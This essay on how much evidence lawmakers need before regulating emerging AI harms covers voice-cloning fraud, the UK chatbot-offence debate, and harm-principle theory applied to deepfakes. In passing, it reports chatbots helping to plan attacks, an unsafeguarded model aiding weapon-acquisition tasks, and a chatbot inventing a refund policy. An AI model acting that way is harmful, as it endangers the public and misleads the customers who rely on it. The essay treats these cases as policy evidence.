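# How much evidence should there be before lawmakers write new rules for an emerging AI harm?

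## What is an evidence threshold for a new rule?

An evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence needed to justify a given rule. Lawmakers apply one, usually without stating it, whenever they decide how to respond to harm from a new technology. They now face that decision often with artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

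A legislator might hear from constituents that swindlers used an AI tool to copy a relative's voice and phoned to ask for money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts advised on, describes documented cases of such fraud, from small payments to a supposed family member to transfers of millions authorised by executives.

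The legislator can do nothing and watch, or leave the matter to the police and existing fraud law. She can require firms that sell voice-copying tools to report misuse, or go further and regulate the tools, for instance by making sellers check that the owner of a voice has agreed to the copy. She can also create a new crime. Evidence that easily justifies a reporting duty may be far too weak to justify a prison sentence, so two people who disagree about whether there is "enough evidence" may have different rules in mind.

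### Harm, emerging harm and trigger

Harm here has a broad but ordinary meaning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legally protected rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). It calls an event an "AI incident" when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms, and an "AI hazard" when the danger is only potential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Counts of AI incidents can therefore differ widely depending on the definition used.

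An emerging harm is one tied to a new technology whose size, frequency or causes are not yet well known. It may be minor or severe. Voice-copying fraud is one example. Reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen since 2021, but Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how often AI-enabled crimes occur or how much damage they do, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them. A rising count could reflect more fraud or more willingness to report it.

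A trigger is an event or measurement that starts a step in rule-making. It differs from a threshold, though the two are easily confused. A single shocking case can trigger a bill even when the evidence for that bill is poor. Good evidence can also go unused for years because nothing prompts anyone to act on it. Lawmakers can deliberately combine the two in an if-then rule, which is agreed in advance and takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

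### Five tests of the evidence

People arguing about whether a harm warrants a rule often use five tests, including seriousness, recurrence and case evidence. Seriousness is how bad the harm is for those it reaches and how many people it could reach. Recurrence is how often the harm happens again relative to how often it could have happened. Fifty fraudulent calls represent a far higher rate of harm among a thousand uses of a voice-copying tool than among a hundred million. Case evidence is documentation of individual incidents, as opposed to statistics on a population. One well-investigated fraud can show exactly what the tool, the telephone company and the bank each contributed, which a survey cannot.

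Public reaction is the concern or anger that shows up in polls, press coverage, campaigns and complaints. Legislators can learn from it what people object to, but it is a much less reliable guide to how common the harm is. The gap test is whether existing law already covers the harm well enough. Telephone fraud is a crime no matter whose voice the swindler uses, so any gap in the voice-copying case probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the duties of the company that sold the tool.

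Who supplies the evidence also matters, because a large body of evidence is weaker than it looks if one interested party assembled most of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options towards a policy they already favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens the options.

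### The needless rule and the late rule

A legislator who sets a threshold risks passing a needless rule, against a harm that was small, temporary or already under control, or passing a rule too late, after people have suffered harm that an earlier rule would have prevented. People harmed because a rule came too late can testify about it, but people who would have built or used a product may not know what they lost if a needless rule keeps it from appearing.

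An invented example shows why moving the threshold can't reduce both needless rules and late ones at once. Suppose a legislature hears of twenty new harms, of which ten will turn out to be serious and ten will turn out to be false alarms. Officials score the evidence for each harm from 0 to 10 when it is first reported. The serious harms score 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The false alarms score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the legislature acts on any score of 6 or more, it passes two needless rules and acts late on four serious harms. If it lowers the threshold to 4, it acts late on only one serious harm but passes five needless rules. If it raises the threshold to 8, it passes no needless rules but acts late on seven serious harms.

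The evidence for some real harms looks weak at first, and the evidence for some false alarms looks strong, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Where to set it depends on how harmful and how likely each error is, a balance that decision theorists express as a formula. Reducing both errors requires evidence that better separates real harms from false alarms, and getting it takes time, money or access to information that companies hold.

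Evidence that a harm is real does not show that a particular rule will reduce it. A rule that fails to reduce a real harm burdens people, as an unnecessary rule would, and leaves victims no better off than if there were no rule. A full threshold therefore requires evidence about both the harm and the remedy, though public debate tends to focus on the harm.

### The ladder of rules

The best-known scheme for matching a government policy's justification to its intrusiveness is the "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics report *Public health* (2007). The lowest rung is to do nothing or only monitor. Above it, in ascending order, are providing information, enabling choice, changing the default option, offering incentives, imposing disincentives such as taxes, restricting choice and eliminating choice, as when the state isolates patients with an infectious disease. Higher rungs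 require stronger justification, and an intrusive policy needs a clear prospect of working.

A similar ladder fits technology, and there are already American examples of the middle rungs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points to a Utah law on chatbots. Curl and Rozenshtein describe Colorado's AI Act and city bans on facial recognition.

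| Rung | Example | Cost if the rule proves needless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Count complaints, commission a survey | Staff time |
| Enforce existing law | Prosecute voice-copying scams as fraud | Little, since the law already applies |
| Disclosure duty | Utah: many chatbots must identify themselves as synthetic | Notices that nobody needed |
| Testing or reporting duty | Developers assess risks and report serious incidents | Paperwork, delay |
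| Conduct standard | Colorado, as enacted in 2024: "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination | Compliance programmes, lawsuits, abandoned products |
| Ban | Some cities forbid their agencies to use facial recognition | Loss of every good use along with the bad |
| Criminal offence | Prison for copying a voice in order to deceive | Convictions, fear of prosecution among lawful users |

Legislators should want more evidence for stricter rules because these impose a larger burden, so a mistake does more harm, and because they are harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a criminal offence, but it cannot give back the years that someone spent in prison under it. A ban can be hard to undo because it stops the very activity that might have shown it to be unnecessary, whereas a reporting duty produces reports that show whether it was needed. For these reasons, *A Path for Science- and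 Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies much the same reasoning to assessing AI systems, arguing that assessors should justify the evidence they demand by the severity of a possible error, how reversible it is and what alternatives exist.

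By contrast, the threshold should be lower when the harm is permanent, because a late rule cannot undo it.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics acknowledges some of the ladder's limits. It presents the ladder as a way to compare options, not as a formula, and insists that doing nothing also needs a justification, since a state without speed limits or blood-alcohol limits would be making a choice that kills people. A deeper problem is that a rule's rung is only a rough guide to its burden. A ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent takes almost nothing of value from anyone, while a documentation duty on every firm that uses software to sort job applications could cost a great deal. Legislators have to look at how many people the actual rule affects and what it stops them doing.

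### Substantive rules and process rules

Substantive rules limit what people may build, sell or do, while process rules require them to document, test or report without banning any product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the difference with food. Banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet concerns process. Its examples of process rules for AI include registering the most powerful systems with the government, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

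The distinction matters because a needless process rule usually does less harm than a needless substantive rule. Suppose a law makes developers register any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If that amount is badly chosen, some companies will fill in forms for nothing. If the same cutoff decided which systems could be sold, it would keep harmless products off the market. Casper and colleagues conclude that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule. Their view is part of an ongoing dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy.

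The line between process rules and substantive rules is less clear than the food example suggests. A duty to test a product is a process rule, but a legislature can make it substantive by adding a sentence that requires the product to pass before it is sold. A process rule can also cost small firms so much that they leave the market, and then it limits what people can sell in practice, though not in law.

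### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Acting too early, they write, can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions", and early measures may even be harmful. But waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

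The 2025 edition described the danger of early action more mildly, as measures that might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". It described the danger of delay more strongly, since a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. The newer glossary keeps the milder wording for early action. The difference matters because an entrenched measure keeps doing damage after it has clearly failed, whereas an unnecessary one wastes effort.

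The dilemma is sharpest for a legislator who must choose between a heavy rule now and nothing until later. The ladder softens it, because a legislator can take a low rung early and keep the high rungs for stronger evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly advises that a public health measure should rest on evidence or, where robust evidence is missing, come with a programme to gather it. People still disagree about whether to act or wait when evidence is weak. Supporters of the precautionary principle hold that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against a serious threat. Their opponents answer that almost anything can look like a serious threat to someone, and that a state which acts on every such fear will pass many needless rules.

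### Harms with victims and harms that people fear

The dilemma is harder for some harms than for others. Some AI harms already have victims. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Legislators can listen to these people, read police files and study particular cases. The data are still patchy and come mostly from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, so the harm counts as emerging, but nobody seriously doubts that it happens. The open questions are how common it is, whether existing law covers it and which rule would help.

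Other harms are feared but have not occurred. The leading example is mass casualties from an AI-assisted attack, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. This is a remote harm, meaning that it depends on further events. Releasing a model injures nobody unless someone then decides to misuse it, obtains the materials and succeeds. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, in this case with a search engine and a library.

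Researchers try to measure marginal risk with "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues report mixed results. Earlier studies found small effects or none, mostly short of statistical significance, but they used few participants and models that were soon outdated. A more recent study found that a model without its safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon. Treaties and security laws restrict more realistic experiments. In 2025 several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, added safeguards to new releases because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

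The hardest question about thresholds is whether such material can justify a rule. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than observed harm, and that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably what it would do. The comparison supports the principle but is weaker for AI, because physicists can calculate a nuclear explosion from well-tested theory, while no theory of that quality predicts how much a chatbot would help an amateur through months of laboratory work. The report also notes that experts reach very different conclusions from the partial evidence on AI's largest risks, with some expecting societal-scale harm to be decades away and others thinking it could come within months.

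The five tests are not equally useful to a legislator here. The harm could hardly be more serious, but there are no attacks to count for recurrence or to study as case evidence, and the public can react only to a prediction. The gap test gives a mixed answer, because murder is already a crime everywhere but a murder prosecution can begin only after people have died.

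## Does existing law already cover the harm?

In England and Wales, civil servants use a written list to check whether existing law leaves a gap. Anyone in government proposing a new crime starts with the Ministry of Justice's guidance, *Introducing or amending criminal offences or penalties*, last updated in July 2025. Before asking ministers to approve the new offence, officials must conclude that it would be proportionate and necessary.

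### Before officials propose a crime

To judge whether a new criminal offence is proportionate, officials consider whether the behaviour warrants a criminal record and whether a civil penalty, such as a regulator's fine, would be enough. If the offence is meant only to deter people, officials look for evidence that it would.

Officials should consider a new crime only if no existing offence covers the behaviour and no other measure would achieve the aim. Even if there is a gap in the law, it may be too small to justify an Act of Parliament. An offence that duplicates existing law can also make prosecutors' work harder.

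In the voice-copying case, any gap in the law probably concerns the seller of the tool, and these requirements leave little room for a new crime. The Fraud Act 2006 already covers anyone who supplies software intending it to be used in fraud. It does not cover a seller who is careless about who buys the tool, but a civil duty might.

Officials who get this far must define the act the new crime would punish, the acts it would leave alone and the state of mind that makes someone guilty. They also complete a Justice Impact Test, a form on which they estimate what the crime would cost the police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation service. Ministry staff take about eight weeks to process it. The Crown Prosecution Service helps to forecast the workload by estimating how many cases the crime would cover, but nobody has to show that the harm has already happened a certain number of times.

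The ministry also tells officials to check whether the police could gather enough evidence to prove each element of the crime in court. "Offences should not be created which are unlikely to be prosecutable," it warns. A new law may be no easier to enforce than the old one against a fraudster who runs downloaded software from an unknown address abroad.

The questions on proportionality and necessity include no minimum number of cases and no separate test of public concern. The closest question is whether criminalising the behaviour is in the public interest, which is different because people can demand a law that would do harm. A manifesto promise is listed among the reasons for considering a new crime, so public concern can lead officials to consider one without counting towards the threshold for creating it. The ministry wrote this guidance for officials, so it does not bind a member of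 Parliament who proposes a crime by amending a bill.

### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) against treating the law of computer networks as a separate subject. Courts decide many cases about horses, he observed, including disputes over sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care. Collecting them into a "law of the horse" would teach little, because the principles that decide them come from contract, negligence and other general subjects. He also feared that legislators make the most mistakes "when the technology is galloping forward". He still supported changing the law to make rules clearer and create property rights where none existed, so that people online could strike their own bargains.

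Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, argued in 1999 that general rules can lose their effect online even when their wording still applies. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website in the 1990s could not tell which visitors were children. Laws against such sales therefore applied online but were much less effective there.

Most law continues to apply when technology changes, but *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, identifies four ways in which legal problems can arise. A new activity may need special rules, as flying needed air traffic control. People may be uncertain how existing law applies. For example, when one woman supplies an egg and another gives birth, a court may be unable to determine from older family law which of them is the mother. A rule may fit badly, covering conduct that lawmakers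 never had in mind (over-inclusion) or missing conduct that it ought to cover (under-inclusion). Or a rule may become obsolete, such as a regulation on tethering horses in a city that no longer has any.

Identifying the problem with existing law helps lawmakers choose a remedy. A court ruling or official guidance may be enough to clarify an uncertain law, but a criminal law that is too narrow to cover the harm usually needs to be amended, because English courts no longer create new crimes.

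### The hackers whom forgery law did not fit

In late 1984, Steven Gold and Robert Schifreen, a journalist, used an engineer's identification number and password to get into Prestel, British Telecom's information and message service. Britain had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. That crime required a "false instrument", which the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 defined to include a disc, tape or other device that stores information. Prosecutors argued that part of the Prestel computer became a false instrument when it received the log-in details.

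A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions, and in 1988 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed. The judges ruled that storing information means keeping it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later, and the computer had kept the details only for the moment it took to check them. The Court of Appeal had added that getting into a computer by a trick was not a crime, and that Parliament would have to decide whether to make it one.

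The case showed that the law was under-inclusive, because no crime covered breaking into a computer and looking around. General law already covered a related harm. In *Cox v Riley* (1986), the courts convicted a man of criminal damage for erasing the programs that controlled his employer's saw.

Parliament filled the gap with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made unauthorised access a crime even if the intruder damages nothing. In the doctoral thesis *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, Wilson (2019) argues that the main offence is now too broad. To keep it from becoming outdated, its drafters left "computer" undefined and criminalised causing a computer to perform a function, so a person can commit the offence without gaining access. The owner's consent also decides what counts as unauthorised, so a company's terms of service can turn a breach of a civil right into a crime.

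The Act also left uncertainty. In 1991 a judge acquitted a man who had entered an unearned discount into a wholesaler's computer, reasoning that the crime required using one computer to break into another. The Court of Appeal corrected that reading the next year.

### Marginal risk as a gap test

Marginal risk is AI policy's version of the gap test. Just as a lawyer looks for harms that existing law doesn't cover, an AI researcher looks for the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues about general-purpose systems that anyone can download, made the idea central to the debate over openly released models.

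Kapoor and colleagues assess the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk those models add, in six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails, then works out how much of it exists without open models and how well current defences, such as spam filters, limit it. Next she looks for evidence of what open models add to the threat and considers how easily people could defend against the increase. Last, she states her assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, at that time, for the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Most of the earlier research they reviewed had left out some of the steps.

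The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the same comparison in a July 2024 report on openly released models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risk.

Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. If each of five model generations raises a risk by 10 per cent over the one before, every release looks like a small step, but the total rise is 61 per cent. A government that compares each model only with its predecessor may never find a reason to act. Marginal risk also does not show whether the law is adequate. Voice-copying tools may greatly expand what swindlers can do even though fraud law still covers every call. A tool that adds no risk may be used in a field that the law has always governed badly.

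### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues broadly against new AI statutes. He says people greet new technologies, from the printing press to elevators to chatbots, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and crime already covers most of what people fear, and that judges can adapt it one dispute at a time, while legislators have to guess where a technology is heading. He also argues that the largest companies have the most to gain from shaping new rules, and that agencies find those rules slow to update. He thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". One of his case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American counterpart of the British hacking law.

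Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, gives an example of general law covering an AI harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and it needed no AI statute to do so. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Some writers on the left also favor using existing law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why anyone would panic "when you could just use existing laws".

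But courts often reveal a gap in the law only after a victim has lost. Prestel's operators learned that hacking was legal when the prosecution of Gold and Schifreen failed, and Parliament acted more than five years after the intrusion. The new Act could not apply to the two men, because a criminal law does not normally reach back to earlier conduct. Civil courts can adapt more freely, but only if someone suffers harm, can afford to sue and refuses to settle, since a settlement leaves no ruling for the next victim to rely on.

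Dickinson's argument is strongest for harms like the invented refund policy, which are small, reversible and easy to bring before a tribunal. It is much weaker for deaths, and for crimes, since judges cannot create new ones. Chisholm would allow a rule before anyone is hurt, provided that lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule, which is reasonable when waiting does little harm but much less so when the first case could cause irreversible harm.

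### A chatbot crime or a wider Online Safety Act?

In March 2026 the British Parliament argued over a gap in the Online Safety Act 2023 that both sides acknowledged. The Act requires services that let users share content or search the internet to reduce the risk of illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom supervises them. It doesn't cover a standalone chatbot that answers from its own model, because the chatbot neither lets users share content nor searches the internet.

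It took time to establish whether the Online Safety Act covered generative AI. In a Commons debate, a committee chair complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on the question (Westminster Brief, *Online Safety*). By 2 March 2026, ministers were describing the Act's application to such services as "uneven" (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). Ofcom had already run into this problem when it investigated the social network X over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

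The government proposed to give a minister the power to extend the Act to more AI services by regulation. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted new crimes instead. One was supplying a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging "activity which threatens public safety", punishable by up to five years in prison. A second covered other illegal content and content harmful to children. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers also set out a defence for suppliers who could prove that they took reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and gave users a way to report such content.

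Kidron argued that the law's coverage was not the only problem. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), which reproduces the official record, she said that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so a child's family has no perpetrator to pursue. Extending a weakly enforced law to more companies would not help that family. She cited a teenager's suicide and tests in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan an attack.

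The government answered that regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law, according to the Parallel Parliament record of the Commons debate. The Online Safety Act applies to companies abroad, where English criminal law does not ordinarily apply. That is a strong point, and the Ministry of Justice's other questions would also have been hard to answer from Kidron's text. Her first offence specified no state of mind, and a prosecutor would have had trouble saying where "activity which threatens public safety" ends.

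But the government's alternative was vague in a different way. According to the Parallel Parliament record, a peer who backed Kidron's amendments objected to a "Henry VIII power", which lets a minister rewrite an Act without passing another. In *Round 2* (2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation called the powers "extremely wide" and said they suggested the government thinks Acts of Parliament are too slow for technology.

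On 18 March the Lords defeated the government by voting 203 to 148 for the first chatbot offence (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The same day, they also agreed, by 83 to 64, to the power the government had proposed. On 14 April the Commons rejected the offences and offered a progress report by the end of the year. Kidron complained of "process, not action" and asked the Lords to insist on the offences, but they voted against doing so on 16 April, by 121 to 115.

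The bill became law on 29 April with the power but without the chatbot offences, as MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported. The power covers only illegal content and the use of AI in serious crimes, so it also leaves out content that is harmful but legal, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). Parliament did make it a crime to supply tools for producing fake nude images, but those tools have a much narrower purpose than a chatbot.

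Extending the Online Safety Act will help only if the Act works, and early evidence is discouraging. In November, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). However, nine months is a short time to judge such a large law. The government's consultation on how to use its new power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027.

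## How serious must a harm be before the conduct becomes a crime?

A legislator who finds a gap in the law still has to decide whether to fill it with a criminal offence. Criminal punishment can take away people's freedom, savings and reputation, and legal philosophers have long argued over what could justify it. They have not agreed on how serious a harm must be before the conduct should become a crime. Their tests mostly concern which harms count and how closely a person must be connected to a harm before the state may punish them for it.

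### Mill and Feinberg on harm

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over people against their will. As Edwards explains in *Harm Principles*, Mill's principle makes preventing harm necessary to justify coercion, but not sufficient. A law that prevents harm may still be too vague to follow, or may violate basic rights such as privacy.

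Mill said little about what harm is. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it in *Harm to Others* (1984) as setting back another person's interests in a way that also wrongs her. A shopkeeper who wins a rival's customers by cutting prices does no harm in this sense, because he sets back the rival's interests without wronging him. Nor does someone who behaves immorally without setting back anybody's interests. Feinberg thought preventing harm was always a good reason for a criminal law, but he also accepted some laws against seriously offensive conduct. His definition still depends on knowing which interests are legitimate. Husak argues in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2023) that without a theory of legitimate interests, people can stretch "harm" to cover almost anything they dislike.

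Feinberg also had a rule for conduct that only risks harm. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct, and vice versa. The rule also takes account of how useful the conduct is, so people should tolerate more risk from driving than from a dangerous prank. Suppose one product has a one in ten chance of costing somebody £1,000, and another has a one in ten thousand chance of costing somebody £1 million. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives £100 in both cases, so if the products are equally useful, the case for banning each is about as strong. Feinberg did not offer this arithmetic as a formula, and it is much harder to do when the loss is a life.

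The harm principle is far less restrictive if it counts risk as well as harm. Husak (1995), in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, a paper about crimes that don't always cause harm, gives the example of teenagers who leave school early. They may be more likely to commit crimes later, so lawmakers could defend a law against dropping out as a way to reduce the risk of harm. Limiting the principle to "unreasonable" risks helps, but legislators then have to weigh the interests of the person taking the risk against those of the possible victims, and rights were supposed to protect people from that kind of weighing.

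### Packer's and Husak's checklists

The American law professor Herbert Packer, in *The Limits of the Criminal Sanction* (1968), imagined a lawmaker who "stops, looks, and listens before he legislates", and set out the conditions under which such a person would choose criminal punishment:

1. Most people see the conduct as a threat to society, and no significant group condones it.
2. Punishing it fits the goals of punishment, such as deterrence.
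3. Suppressing it will not discourage desirable conduct.
4. Police and courts can enforce the law even-handedly.
5. Enforcing it will not put the criminal justice system under severe strain.
6. There is no reasonable alternative to the criminal law.

The last condition resembles the necessity test that British officials apply. Packer thought almost any conduct carries some risk to others, so he treated harm as a question of degree. According to the encyclopedia article *Criminalization and Decriminalization*, he wanted the risk to be substantial and excluded harms so slight that judges would be unwilling to impose real punishment for them.

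Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers University, proposed seven limits in a 2008 book. Green, in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, reviews them in turn:

1. The law aims at a harm or evil that is not trivial.
2. The conduct is wrongful.
3. Offenders deserve the punishment, and it is no harsher than they deserve.
4. People who want the law carry the burden of justifying it.
5. The state has a substantial and legitimate interest in the law's aim.
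6. The law directly advances that aim.
7. The law reaches no further than the aim requires.

Husak illustrates the burden of justification with doughnuts. Because doughnuts are unhealthy, the state might be justified in taxing them or banning ads for them. It would not be justified in making it a crime to eat them, because people have a small interest in eating doughnuts and a very large one in staying out of prison.

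Husak's demand that a law advance its aim comes closer to an evidence threshold than any other item on either list. He wants empirical evidence that a criminal law will work, and he thinks few reforms would do more to shrink the criminal law than requiring it. Drug laws are his main example, since banning one drug may simply move its users to another. Green would add the costs of enforcement to the list, including the burden on prisoners' families. *Criminalization and Decriminalization* also favours weighing costs against benefits, but notes that people who recommend this generally concede that they have little quantitative data.

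A more damaging criticism is that Husak's limits may rule out few new offences. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that Britain's newer terrorism and money-laundering offences pass his tests once lawmakers present them as protecting vulnerable potential victims. If so, tests that Husak wrote to restrain the growth of the criminal law could be used to justify it.

### Remote harm and fair imputation

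Many proposed technology crimes concern remote harm, which Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch analyse in *Crimes, Harms and Wrongs* (2011). Conduct can be dangerous in general but harmless on a particular occasion, which lawyers call abstract endangerment. Driving over the alcohol limit, for example, is a crime even on an empty road. Other conduct leads to harm only if somebody later chooses to do wrong, as when a person keeps a handgun that someone later decides to fire. Some conduct does harm only when many people do it. One household's waste may make no difference to a river that the waste of a thousand households would poison. For such pollution, Feinberg preferred an agency that grants and withdraws licences.

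Punishing people for remote harm can mean punishing some who never harm anyone. Husak points out that a law can satisfy a principle requiring only that it prevent harm, yet fail one requiring that the forbidden conduct itself be harmful. For instance, a ban on alcohol might reduce domestic violence, though most drinkers are not violent.

Simester and von Hirsch add an objection about fairness, known as the problem of fair imputation. An adult who decides to commit a crime is responsible for that decision. If the state punishes someone else because she made the crime possible, her freedom comes to depend on how strangers behave. On this view, legislators need to show more than that her conduct raised the risk. They also need a reason to hold her responsible for what the other person did, for instance that she encouraged him, helped him or endorsed his plan. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder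 to a burglar has done nothing wrong, but that changes if he has told her he plans to use it to break into a house.

The objection is strong against punishment but much weaker against other rules. A handgun licensing scheme, for example, burdens careful owners without blaming them for anyone's crimes. The objection also weakens when something is so dangerous that whoever handles it should have a duty to keep it from other people. A laboratory worker who leaves a deadly virus unlocked is responsible for her own carelessness, regardless of what a thief does with the virus.

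Husak's 1995 paper raises a related puzzle. A man who runs a school for bank robbers is surely committing a crime, but it is hard to say whose rights he violates before any of his students robs a bank. Husak concludes that he violates nobody's rights, but that the state may still punish him because he unreasonably increases the risk that someone else will violate them.

### Making a sexual deepfake, supplying the tool, possessing the tool

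A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made image or video that falsely shows a real person naked or having sex. Suppose a man makes one of a colleague without her consent and sends it around the office. He wrongs her and damages her reputation and working life, so the act meets Mill's condition and Feinberg's definition even though the sex never happened. Strikwerda (2013), in *When Should Virtual Cybercrime Be Brought under the Scope of the Criminal Law?*, applied Feinberg's principles to acts such as stealing objects inside online games, and argued that a virtual act can be a crime only if it has consequences outside the virtual environment. The colleague's humiliation is such a consequence. Packer's conditions also hold, since few people condone such conduct, a ban suppresses little of value, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy against someone who is anonymous or has no money. A narrow law that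 covers only images made without consent would satisfy Husak too, if there were evidence that it worked.

The case for criminalizing the video is weaker if the man shows it to nobody. The colleague's reputation is intact and she may never learn that the file exists. Feinberg accepted that people can suffer harm without knowing it, and she has a plausible interest in nobody making such a video of her. But that interest alone would also count against an explicit pencil sketch kept in a locked drawer, which few legislators would make a crime. The better argument is that files leak, and she can never recall the copies. On that argument, private creation is a form of abstract endangerment, and its seriousness depends on how often such files get out, which is a question of fact. Enforcement is also difficult, because the police would rarely find the video unless they were searching his devices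 for another reason.

Supplying the tool raises the problem of fair imputation, because the victim is harmed only if a customer chooses to use it. Suppose a company's app does nothing except turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. The company designed the app for the wrong its customers commit and earns money each time they commit it, so it is much more like a shopkeeper who sells a ladder knowing the buyer plans to commit a crime with it than one who merely sells ladders. The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty, provides a precedent. Its offence of "misuse of devices" covers people who supply tools designed mainly for hacking and intend others to use them for it. Britain's new offence of supplying tools for fake nude images follows similar reasoning.

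The more lawful uses a tool has, the weaker the case for punishing its developer. Feinberg's rule gives weight to the lawful uses of a general image generator, such as illustrating a children's book. If a developer releases such a model for anyone to download, two other people's choices may separate her from the victim, as when one stranger retrains it to make nudes and another uses the result. Criminal punishment would be hard to defend unless she knew of the plan and helped with it. A civil duty to block obvious requests would be easier to justify. Husak also asks whether the law would work. People who lose a specialised app may turn to a free model on their own computers, as drug users switch drugs. Some would not bother, since the app, unlike the model, requires no skill, but a legislator could only guess how many.

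Possession alone is the hardest of these acts to justify punishing. A teenager who downloads the app harms nobody unless he later uses it, and he may never do so. Possessing the app is usually compared to possessing burglar's tools. Husak thinks possessing the tools should be a crime, although he cannot name anyone whose rights the owner violates. An app with only one use is stronger evidence of its owner's purpose than a crowbar is. Still, a researcher might keep a copy to build software that detects fakes, and a victim might keep one to find out how somebody made the images of her.

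Requiring the prosecution to prove that the owner meant to use the app on someone without consent would answer most of these worries. It would also make convictions rare, so legislators may be tempted to relax the requirement. Duff's *A Criminal Law for Citizens* describes how British terrorism law did this for the offence of possession for terrorist purposes. Prosecutors need only prove possession in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of such a purpose, and the defendant then has to show an innocent one. Under a similar rule for deepfake apps, someone who had forgotten the app on an old phone could have to show that they had no plan to misuse it.

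### The missing amount of proof

These tests define the kind of harm a legislator should look for, but not how much evidence she needs that the harm occurs. Husak puts the burden on those who want the law but does not say how heavy it is. Feinberg's rule requires a probability but does not specify how to arrive at it. The rule applies in the same way to a figure of one in ten thousand whether it comes from twenty years of accident records or from a guess at a meeting.

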